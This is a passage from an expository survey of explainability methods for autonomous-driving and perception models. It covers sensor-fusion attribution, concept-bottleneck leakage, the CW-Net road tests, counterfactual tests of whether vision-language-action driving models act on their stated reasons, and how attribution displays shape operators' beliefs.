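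Sound is easier, because people can listen to the parts of a recording that an attribution marks. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses recordings with planted false cues, such as laughter that accompanies applause or wind that accompanies birdsong. For all five pairs of sounds, networks trained with the cue recognised fewer of the target sounds in clean recordings than networks trained without it. When the cue was present, they recognised more in four of the five cases, so those four networks had evidently learned to use it. The fifth, trained on dogs together with clocks, showed no sign of using the cue, so an explanation that attributed its decisions to the clock would have been wrong.

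The paper's method takes many recordings, collects the moments that explanations mark as influential, and looks for sounds that recur among them. An engineer could then listen to a few groups of similar clips instead of inspecting thousands of charts.

### Splitting one model's output by sensor

When a car with sensor fusion brakes, an engineer may want to know how much each sensor contributed. Some fusion models contain a weight for each sensor that seems to show this. In *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), the average weight of the lidar was 45.7 percent, with the camera making up the rest. The lidar's weight changed little with the number of lidar points on an object, from 44 percent for fewer than five points to 48.5 percent for more than a hundred. The paper suggests that the model makes good use of sparse points. But the weight may also be a poor measure of contribution, since it only scales a signal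 that may be close to zero. *ReSPEC* (2026) instead traces gradients back to each sensor and combines them into one score per sensor for the whole scene.

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, split the output itself. The difficulty is that a network's activation units are not linear. The most common type passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so whether the camera's signal gets through a unit can depend on what the radar adds to it. The method gets around this in four steps:

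1. Run the network normally with all sensors, and record the ratio of output to input at every activation unit. For the common type, this ratio is 1 or 0.
2. Replace each unit with a multiplication by its recorded ratio, and fix the scaling in the layers that normalise their inputs. The network is now linear.
3. Run it again, with the camera signal, the radar signal and the network's built-in constants (its bias terms) in three separate streams.
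4. Read off the three outputs, which add up exactly to the original output.

Suppose a detection score is the sum of two such units.

| | Camera | Radar | Constant | Sum | Recorded ratio | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit is off, so its row adds nothing to the score, and the score of 2.5 splits into 3 from the camera, −1 from the radar and 0.5 from the constants. But if the radar signal were zero, the second unit would switch on, and the units would output 3.5 and 2, for a score of 5.5. Removing the radar would therefore raise the score by 3, although its share in the split is only −1. The linear network matches the real one exactly for this scene with all sensors on, but not with a sensor missing.

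Using nuScenes data, Park and colleagues applied the method to SimpleBEV, a network that marks vehicles on a bird's-eye map. This produced maps that a person can read, one for each sensor and one for the constants. In one scene, the radar map clearly showed a vehicle that was faint in the camera map.

The separation was tested by replacing one sensor's data with data from an unrelated moment. When the radar data was replaced, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.05 for radar and 1.00 for the camera. Replacing the camera data gave 0.15 for the camera map and 1.00 for the radar map. Without the linearisation, replacing the radar data also changed the camera map, whose correlation fell to 0.76.

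The perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The test kept the ratios from the original scene, so the new radar data could not reach the camera stream. The test shows that the streams are separate, but it can't show that the linear network describes what the real network would do with different radar data.

The map from the constants has a related weakness, which is that it showed some of the vehicles even though it receives no sensor data. Park and colleagues explain that the constants pass through the pattern of ratios recorded in a run with both sensors. Some of the sensors' contribution is therefore counted in the constant term, which is assigned to neither sensor. The researchers also tried using SHAP to divide this term between the sensors. This separated the sensors better than SHAP alone but less cleanly than the original method, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.89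 for the sensor whose data stayed the same.

Attention layers, which many recent networks use, cause a further problem because they multiply signals together. A product of camera and radar signals doesn't belong to either sensor, so the method assigns it to the constants. The more a network combines its sensors in this way, the less of its decision the camera and radar maps explain.

The method needs two runs of the network, whereas exact Shapley values for three sensors need eight. This saving is fairly small, so an engineer could calculate both and see how far they differ.

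### Where camera and lidar disagree

Park and colleagues warn against judging the radar's influence by comparing the fused model with one that uses only the camera. If the fused model finds a vehicle that the camera-only model misses, the radar isn't necessarily the reason, because the two models learned from different inputs.

Such comparisons can still show where each kind of sensor tends to fail. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a separate lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects.

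| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m away | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m away | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
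| Over 50 m away | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

The camera alone found 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks. A cone is so small that few laser pulses hit it, while a truck reflects many even from far away. The camera's advantage was greatest between 10 and 30 metres, where the lidar points are already sparse but the image is still sharp enough for small objects. The exact figures depend on the detectors. With an older camera detector, the camera alone found 6.4 percent of pedestrians instead of 13.7, which was still a higher share than for cars.

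Cao and colleagues trained a model made of decision trees to predict the outcome for each object from its distance, direction, number of lidar points, visibility, category and size. They then explained this model with Shapley values to find out which of these properties matter most.

Distance complicates the choice of replacements for absent features. A pedestrian 45 metres away might have three lidar points. If the replacement point counts come from the whole dataset, some belong to nearby trucks with hundreds of points, which a pedestrian at that distance can't have. Cao and colleagues therefore took replacements only from objects in the same distance band.

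The leading factor then differed in each band. For objects within 10 metres, it was the number of lidar points. It was the object's category from 10 to 30 metres, its size from 30 to 50 metres, and the distance itself beyond 50 metres. Analysing all objects together hid these differences and ranked the number of points first, distance second and category third.

Some of the change may come from the bands themselves. Distance can't have much influence in the band from 0 to 10 metres because it varies little there, whereas the last band has no upper limit. Direction lost influence in the same way when the researchers also separated objects in front of the car from those behind it. But the order of the leading factors stayed the same when they moved the boundaries between bands.

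The tree model also predicts some outcomes better than others. It scored 0.81 for objects that neither detector found but 0.45 for those that only the camera found, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Its explanations of the camera's advantage are therefore the least certain.

These results show where two separate detectors miss objects, but they don't explain why a fused model made a particular decision. They seem to carry over to fused models to some extent. Cao and colleagues turned the patterns into a map of how reliable each sensor is at each location and added it to four fusion detectors. Average precision rose by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in three of them. The fourth, which already adapted its fusion to the scene, showed no significant gain.

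The study covers only missed objects, so it can't explain why a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. It also leaves out weather and lighting, because the datasets don't record them for each object. If a camera missed a pedestrian in the glare of a low sun, the analysis could link the miss only to properties such as the pedestrian's distance or size.

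## Can a few concepts or sentences stand in for thousands of inputs?

A heat map or a coloured point cloud leaves the viewer to work out what the coloured parts are. An operator with only a few seconds would rather read "close to cyclist" than search for a cyclist among the influential points. Some researchers therefore force the model to base its decision on named concepts, and others train it to write a sentence about the decision. Both kinds of explanation are easy to read, but they may not describe what the model computed.

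### How a concept bottleneck works

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder turns the input into a short list of scores, one per concept, and a predictor calculates the decision from those scores alone. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) writes the output for an input x as f(g(x)), where g is the encoder and f is the predictor.

Suppose a driving model has three concepts, each with a score from 0 to 1, and the predictor is

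braking score = 5 × (close to cyclist) + 6 × (approaching stopped vehicle) + 8 × (light is red).

The vehicle brakes if the braking score is above 3. For one camera image of 150,528 numbers, the encoder gives concept scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. The braking score is 4.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 5.5, and an operator can see that most of it comes from the cyclist. If the cyclist score were zero, the braking score would be 1.0 and the vehicle would not brake, so the counterfactual test takes one line of arithmetic and no edited image. Even exact Shapley values take little compute, because ten concepts have 1,024 combinations and only the small predictor has to run for each of them.

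Training requires examples with two kinds of label, the right decision and the presence or absence of every concept. In joint training, a program adjusts both parts together to minimise

L_y + λ · L_c,

where L_y is the error in the decisions, L_c is the error in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. In sequential training, the program trains the encoder first and then trains the predictor on the encoder's scores. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels instead.

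People can also overwrite a score, which researchers call an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. If the model's decisions improve as people supply more correct concepts, that is evidence it uses them roughly as an expert would.

### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score is a number with many decimal places, and training can use those decimals to store other information. Suppose the only concept is "road is wet", and the vehicle should stop whenever the traffic light is red. The light is red half of the time, whatever the weather. Joint training could lead to these scores:

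| | Green light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dry road | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept is correct every time. But a flexible predictor can learn to stop at 0.2 and 0.9 and to keep driving at 0.1 and 0.8, so the vehicle also obeys every light. The operator's display would show the state of the road as the only reason for stopping.

Researchers call this leakage, and they define it with mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits that A reveals about B on average. In the example, the true state of the road, C, reveals nothing about the right decision, Y, so I(C; Y) = 0. The score Ĉ reveals it completely, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit. Task leakage is the case where

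I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

Inter-concept leakage is similar, except that the score of one concept reveals more about another concept than its true value does.

Leakage can also make interventions harmful. If an operator sets "road is wet" to exactly 1, this erases the information about the light and gives the predictor a value that never appeared in training.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that classified people as male or female. The model stored the name of a basketball team in the score for "young", because the team helped it predict "male". Such leakage doesn't make the decisions worse, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal it.

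### Finding and removing leakage

One test for leakage shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels are as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but they no longer describe the images. If the retrained model still makes accurate decisions, its concept scores must carry information that the labels don't contain. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test and found no sign of leakage in a new model but strong leakage in an older design, LF-CBM.

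Another approach is to calculate mutual information for the true concepts and for the predicted ones, and compare the two. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) did this for four designs, using a measure of task leakage that is zero when there is none. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002. Its concepts contain almost no hidden information, but they also don't determine the decision, because ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead.

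Such measurements are estimates. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of leakage depended strongly on the number of features and concepts, and that the measurement's stability depended on which classifier they used. They worked mainly with artificial data.

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 1 (yes) or 0 (no) before the predictor receives it. In the example, 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, so the information about the light is lost. Independent training has a similar effect, because the predictor learns only from zeros and ones and never learns to use the decimals. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also describes training with an information bottleneck, which is meant to keep everything about the concept in the representation and nothing else.

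With any of these remedies, the vehicle in the example would no longer stop at red lights unless someone added "light is red" to the list of concepts, and for real traffic nobody knows in advance everything the list should contain. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are the normal case and that some leakage is therefore useful. In an experiment with bird photographs, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when the list of concepts was shortened. The paper proposes allowing leakage but training the model so that its decisions also stay accurate when people set all the concepts by hand.

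This argument is good if the concepts are meant to let people correct the model, but it is less convincing for an operator who only reads them. If a vehicle stops for a red light but reports a wet road as the reason, the explanation is misleading even if the vehicle drives well.

Some designs make the extra information explicit by sending the predictor a set of unnamed numbers, called a side channel, along with the concepts. An engineer can then at least measure how much those numbers contributed to a decision.

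### CW-Net in a real car

The most prominent test of concepts in a self-driving car used the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published the work in *Nature* in September 2026, two years after the preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024).

CW-Net adds a concept classifier to the middle of an existing planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, it works as follows:

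1. The first part of the planner processes the scene as before.
2. The classifier converts the result into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose the vehicle's path.
4. A display shows the concepts while the car drives.

The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples and trained the whole network to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that the network's driving performance differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1 percent.

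As with the earlier models of two identical sensors, similar performance doesn't prove that CW-Net's decisions depend on the same things as the original planner's. This would matter if a company kept the original planner in control and used CW-Net only to explain it, but not if CW-Net drives the car, because its concepts then belong to the model that makes the decisions.

The researchers tested the system with a safety driver on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. They used an experimental planner with known gaps that the explanations could reveal.

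The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although none was there. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data. The concept of a stopped vehicle doesn't show which inputs made the planner behave as if one were there, so an engineer would still need an attribution or further experiments to find out.

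The car also stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The safety driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display showed that it wasn't. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and an emergency system stopped the car when it got too close. After seeing the display, the driver became more careful around the cyclist, and later analysis confirmed that the caution was justified.

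The parked vehicle case is weaker evidence about what caused the decision. Kenny and colleagues used a variant in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner, so the displayed concepts did not determine the decision. Like a probe, they could show only what information was available in the planner.

The preprint also reports an online experiment with 120 participants. Their average agreement with a wrong belief about the car was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. According to MIT News, the participants were not experts, and the driving situations came from the roads of Las Vegas. The difference is large and fits what happened with the safety driver, but it comes from cases in which people's natural guess was wrong. In ordinary cases, explanations could do harm by replacing a correct guess with an incorrect label.

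### How much the concepts in CW-Net can explain

That risk depends on how accurate the labels are. The preprint gives a recall of 77 percent, meaning the classifier detected a concept in 77 of every 100 cases where it was present. Precision was only 23 percent, so about 23 of every 100 labels it assigned were correct.

A classifier can have such low precision and still usually be right. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 moments. With the preprint's figures, the classifier would detect 77 of them and give 258 false alarms in the other 9,900 moments. It would be right 97 percent of the time, mostly because it correctly gave no label when the concept was absent. But an operator mainly notices the labels that appear, and more than three-quarters of those would be wrong.

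A false label can still be a faithful explanation. In the cone case, "approaching stopped vehicle" misdescribed the road but was useful because it correctly described what the planner was acting on. However, a false label can also come from a classifier mistake, and an operator cannot tell the difference from the display. A missing label is ambiguous too. In the cyclist case its absence was informative, but with a recall of 77 percent, the classifier also omits the label in nearly a quarter of the cases where the concept is present.

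MIT News and Tomov call the explanations causally faithful because the final part of the planner acts on the concepts. This guarantees that the decision passes through the concept scores, but leakage could still make the scores carry information that their names don't describe. With precision this low, an engineer should test for leakage before taking the names literally.

The concepts also replace far fewer inputs than the size of a car's sensor data suggests. The planner in the preprint receives a list of objects from the perception system, not millions of pixels and lidar points. Such a list is short (189 numbers for the boxes in an average nuScenes frame). If perception misses a pedestrian, CW-Net can't explain why, because the pedestrian isn't in the data the planner receives.

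The explanation also leaves out what happens after the planner. In the cyclist case, the display correctly described a plan that the car didn't carry out, and it omitted the emergency system that stopped the car. The most useful label for an operator asking "why did we stop?" would have been "emergency braking", which requires no analysis of a neural network.

### Sentences from a driving model

A sentence can express things that a fixed list of concepts can't, such as "nudge right because the truck is blocking the left side". Early systems produced sentences with a separate program. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) describes one for operators of underwater vehicles, who get little information during a mission because underwater communication is slow and unreliable. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict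 which behaviour the vehicle's software would activate. The path through the tree gave a behaviour, a reason and a time, such as "obstacle avoidance, obstacle found", and a language model turned these into a sentence. In simulation, the tree matched the vehicle's main changes of behaviour. However, the reason in the sentence came from the tree and could differ from the one in the vehicle's software.

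Newer systems produce the sentence and the driving plan with the same model. A vision-language-action model is a language model that also receives camera images and outputs a path for the vehicle. It works in two steps. From the scene x, it generates a text c that describes the situation and the reason for the next manoeuvre. It then generates the path a from both x and c. In symbols,

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x).

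Because the scene is also an input to the second step, the model can calculate the path from the images alone. A sentence that sounds right and fits the path therefore doesn't show that the model used it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. Writing out reasons could improve a model's driving even if it doesn't act on those reasons.

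Researchers can test whether the path depends on the model's written reason by keeping the images the same, replacing the reason with a different one, and measuring how much the path changes. If the path does depend on the reason, it should change to match the new one.

### Inserting a pedestrian into the text

In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a planner that combines images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view and gives it to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The planner outputs six points that the vehicle should reach over the next three seconds. The researchers changed the explanation before the plan on nuScenes recordings and compared the resulting plans with those made with no text or with neutral text of the same length.

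| Change to the explanation | Recordings | Change in path length | Without the vehicle's own speed and motion as a separate input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning | 2,691 | −0.48 m | −0.75 m |
| … with a pedestrian present | 578 | −0.46 m | −0.78 m |
| … with no pedestrian present | 2,113 | −0.49 m | −0.74 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | 879 | +0.60 m | +0.31 m |
| … with the road free | 493 | +0.64 m | +0.39 m |
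| … with the road blocked | 386 | +0.55 m | +0.21 m |

The text clearly influenced the plan in the expected direction. But the pedestrian warning had almost the same effect whether or not there was a pedestrian, and the clearance message made the planned path longer even when something was blocking the road. In this sense, the plan depends too much on the text. Winter and colleagues warn that language may dominate visual evidence.

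The effects are also small. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a path half a metre shorter means the car slows only slightly, far less than it would to stop for a pedestrian. Most of the plan must therefore come from something other than the warning.

Some of the text's influence has little to do with its meaning. A generic sentence lengthened the plan by 0.96 metres when the vehicle was stationary. Winter and colleagues suspect that the model associates sentences with the start of movement, because sentences often followed a cue to proceed in training.

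GridDriver can write its explanation before or after the plan. The editing test used explanations written before the plan, but the version that ran in a research vehicle wrote them afterwards. An explanation written after the plan can't have influenced it, although both come from the same model and the same view of the scene. The passengers therefore read a description of the plan, and someone has to check its accuracy separately. A reviewer checked 200 such explanations against the camera images and found 80 percent fully correct. Those explanations came from a version without the separate motion input. In one failure, the model slowed near a dead end at a construction site and its explanation cited a moving vehicle, although the cars nearby were parked.

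### Do other driving models follow their reasons?

Other models respond to edited reasons in quite different ways. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of them with several kinds of edit. They measured how far the path moved when they only reworded the reason, and subtracted this from the effect of every other edit. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average shift of the path, in metres, for three models on the same set of recordings.

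| Edit | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite it to state a different decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Use the decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path changed more when the reason was missing than when it was wrong, so the path depends mainly on whether some text is in the right place. The fourth model, ORION, showed the same pattern on other recordings. When the researchers rewrote its reason to state a different decision, the path moved no more than it did after a harmless rewording.

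Alpamayo-1.5, from the chip company NVIDIA, comes closest to using its reasons, since all three edits that changed the meaning had a clear effect. But the strongest of these edits moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. This comparison is a little harsh, because a good driver should rely more on the view of the road than on a sentence about it, but it still shows that the sentence is far from a complete account of the plan.

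A simpler check, which needs no editing, compares the direction given in a model's text with the path it produces. When the text said left, AutoVLA's path ended up on the left in 187 of 202 cases in one dataset and 66 of 74 in another. The rates for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121) were close to chance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints of the paths described as going left and those described as going right were within a centimetre of each other.

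The kind of manoeuvre may partly explain this. A car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it was heading, and the check would count this as a contradiction. But if such cases explained everything, the two groups of paths would probably differ by more than a centimetre.

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. AutoVLA describes its direction well, but the content of its reasons hardly affects what it does. Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the content of its reasons but describes its direction badly. A sentence can match the action because both come from the same scene, even if neither causes the other. A match may be enough for an operator who only wants to know what the car will do next, but an investigator who wants to know why it acted needs the causal link.

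### Training models to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues found that when a model's driving improves, the reasons it gives do not reliably improve too. A human annotator compared 200 responses from two versions of Alpamayo, one before and one after additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The later version often predicted better paths even when its reason was no better, or when neither version's reason matched the scene.

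The researchers then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links in each response:

- from the scene to the description of it
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the chosen manoeuvre
- from the manoeuvre to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

A response counts as consistent only if all five links hold. Before reinforcement learning, 28 percent of a driving model's responses to German road scenes were consistent. Rewarding accurate paths raised this to 43 percent. Adding a reward from Pinocchio raised it to 61 percent, but the average path error was about 4 percent higher than with the accuracy reward alone.

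The improvement is probably real, but the way it was measured favours Pinocchio, which learned from judgments by Google's Gemini, the same model that graded the final responses. Gemini's judgments did agree with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could satisfy all five links by calculating the path from the images alone and writing a reason that matches it.

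They also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 road scenes. A model passed if its reason and its path both responded properly to the hazard and were consistent with each other. The model trained with Pinocchio passed in 7.6 percent of cases and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6 percent. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with 66 scenes the difference is about five successes against three, which could easily be chance. The low pass rates matter more than the difference, because an operator would most need a truthful reason when a rare hazard appears. Some of the failures may have occurred because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

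### Removing objects from the picture

Researchers can edit the text to see whether a plan depends on a sentence. To see whether the plan depends on the objects that people would name, they can remove those objects from the images and fill the gaps with an image generator.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, did this for 210 nuScenes scenes and the model Alpamayo 1. A detector found the objects in the front camera image, and an image generator removed them one at a time, which gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited pictures. The driving model produces several possible paths for each picture. The researchers averaged the paths for each picture and measured the mean distance between the original average path and the edited one:

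AD = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖p̄_t(edited) − p̄_t(original)‖,

where p̄_t is the average position at time step t and T is the number of steps.

| Object removed | Number of objects | Mean shift of the path | Share that ranked first in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 7.9% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 5.0% |

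These priorities seem sensible at first. Traffic lights affected the path more than cars did, although the lights cover far fewer pixels. Among the 119 lights whose colour the researchers could determine, removing a red one shifted the path by 0.76 metres and removing a green one by 0.23 metres.

The results for single scenes are much less reassuring. In one scene, the most influential object was something the detector had labelled a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the vehicle's path. With about 15 objects per scene, an object picked at random would rank first about 7 percent of the time, and people and traffic lights ranked first only slightly more often.

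The rankings were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis with three random seeds, only 5.7 percent of objects kept the same rank, and about 40 percent of those in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. For example, a scene may contain several reasons to stop, such as a person on a crossing and two red lights, so removing one changes little. Occlusion had the same weakness in the earlier detector example, where the camera and lidar overlapped.

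But random variation between the sampled paths could produce the same instability. The editing itself could too, because removing a large object such as a bus forces the generator to invent a large part of the picture. The objects that ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those that ranked second. Removing an object also brought the model's best path closer to what the human driver did in 49.3 percent of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's choice depends on the scene as a whole, but the figure would also be about half if many of the shifts went in a random direction.

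Alpamayo 1 normally uses several cameras and a sequence of images, but here it received one still picture from the front camera, with the other cameras' inputs set to zero. The averages for classes of objects are therefore more trustworthy than any single ranking, but neither necessarily describes the model in normal use.

Panda and colleagues also checked whether the model represented objects by name, using a technique that translates a language model's intermediate values into words. Removing an object barely lowered the probability of the word for it, and for buses the probability rose slightly. The researchers infer that the model encodes the geometry of the scene rather than the names of objects. However, the technique was designed for ordinary language models, and it may miss names stored in another form.

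### Named objects and real causes

Manalu and colleagues were more selective, removing only the objects that a model had named as its reason, from all the relevant cameras and images. The models' descriptions then no longer mentioned the removed object, which is good evidence that the descriptions depend on what the cameras show. However, the new path did not always match the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its description changed to a nudge to the left, but its path stayed about the same.

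Models also react to objects that should make no difference. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) masked objects in driving scenes and found that models changed their decisions about equally often whether or not the masked object was a cause of the decision, while people changed theirs only when it was.

To judge such results, researchers need to know which objects should matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts objects into three groups. When a car drives through a green light, past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing and a parked car on the shoulder, the light is active because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is dormant because they have no effect now but would have one if they stepped into the road. The parked car is a distractor. A removal test can detect only active objects. If removing the waiting pedestrian doesn't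 change the car's path, the model may still be tracking the pedestrian correctly, and an operator would want to know whether it is.

The researchers asked 13 models questions about these distinctions. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The researchers also described a change to the scene, such as a different traffic light, and compared each model's predicted path with a reference path. Models that answered the questions well did not predict better paths. A model's ability to answer questions about causes is therefore poor evidence that it acts on them.

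A model can act on an object that people can name, but for a bad reason. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) linked the internal values of end-to-end driving models to concepts and found that learned correlations without a causal basis often affected the models' predictions. *Fail2Drive* (2026) describes how this can happen in the driving simulator CARLA, where pedestrians appear only when they are relevant to the situation. A model trained there may learn to react strongly to any pedestrian. The explanation "pedestrian" would correctly name what its decision depended on, but it would be the same for a model that had learned when pedestrians matter. The Fail2Drive benchmark distinguishes the two models by testing whether the vehicle drives past a crowd on the pavement, as it should.

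## Do displays of influence help the people who supervise the machine?

An explanation can correctly identify the pedestrian that influenced the machine's decision and still fail because the operator misreads it or has no time to look at it. In the most detailed experiments, students supervised simulated unmanned vehicles with help from a program that recommended what to do. Showing them how the program had reached its recommendation usually made them faster and often more willing to accept good advice, but it did little to help them reject bad advice. Different displays of the same scores can also lead an operator to quite different beliefs.

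### Choices for the designer

A designer can show attribution scores as a heat map over the camera image, as ranked bars, or as a frame around the most influential object. A heat map shows which parts of the image were influential but doesn't name them. Bars name each feature, and people judge length more precisely than brightness, but the viewer has to find the feature in the scene. A frame is the quickest to read, but it shows only that an object's score passed some threshold, not by how much or which other objects came close.

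The designer also has to decide where and when explanations appear. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish explanations that are part of the main control display, explanations on a separate display, and a hybrid in which the operator calls them up on demand. The designer could also show explanations only with an alarm. This keeps the screen clear, but the operator never learns what an explanation looks like in normal operation.

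People can relate only about four variables to one another, so a bar chart of 20 features helps them look up a single feature more than it helps them understand how the features combine. A shorter list needs a cut-off, however, and the cut-off has a surprisingly large effect.

### One set of scores, five beliefs

Suppose a car brakes with a force of 1.00 in some unit, and a program attributes this force to parts of the scene. (The numbers are invented.)

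| Part of the scene | Contribution to braking |
|---|---|
| Parked van | +0.22 |
| Cyclist | +0.20 |
| Shadow on the road | +0.18 |
| Brake lights of the car ahead | +0.10 |
| 60 other regions, 0.01 each | +0.60 |
| Green traffic light | −0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 |

The display highlights every part whose score is above a cut-off.

| Rule for highlighting | What lights up | What the operator may believe |
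|---|---|---|
| Above 0.21 | Van | The car is braking for the van |
| Above 0.19 | Van and cyclist | The car is leaving room for the cyclist to pass the van |
| Above 0.15 | Van, cyclist and shadow | The network has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle |
| Above 0.005 | Everything except the green light | The car has no particular reason |
| Above 0.25, ignoring the sign | Green light | The car has misread the traffic light |

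All five displays are accurate, and the first three differ only because the scores are 0.02 apart. An operator would probably let the car continue with a cut-off of 0.19, but might take over with a cut-off of 0.15. The last display is the most misleading, because the green light was the strongest reason not to brake.

As a precaution, the display can state how much of the influence the highlighted parts account for. The positive scores add up to 1.30. The van accounts for 17 percent of that total, the van and the cyclist together for 32 percent, and all three highlighted parts for 46 percent. An operator who reads "17 percent" is less likely to take the van as the whole explanation.

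On a colour scale without a cut-off, a viewer can place a single spot in only about five classes of brightness. If full brightness stands for 0.22, each class is 0.044 wide, so the van, the cyclist and the shadow all fall in the brightest one. The designer must also choose between a fixed scale and one that shows the highest score in each image at full brightness. A scene whose highest score is 0.02 would look almost blank on the fixed scale, but as dramatic as this one on the adjusting scale.

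Comparing the chosen action with a nearby alternative can also change the ranking. Suppose the planner also considered steering left around the van, and the van adds 0.22 to the scores of both braking and steering left. Its contrast score, the difference between those two contributions, is 0. If the cyclist adds 0.20 to braking and subtracts 0.15 from steering left, its contrast score is 0.35, which places it above the van. Unlike the original scores, the contrast scores explain why the planner chose to brake instead of going around the van.

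### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

Research on operators has mostly dealt with a broader idea than attribution, called transparency. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model that many of the later experiments use. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, asked what a display has to show so that a person can understand a machine in a similar way. They distinguish three levels:

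1. The machine's current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
3. What it expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the prediction is.

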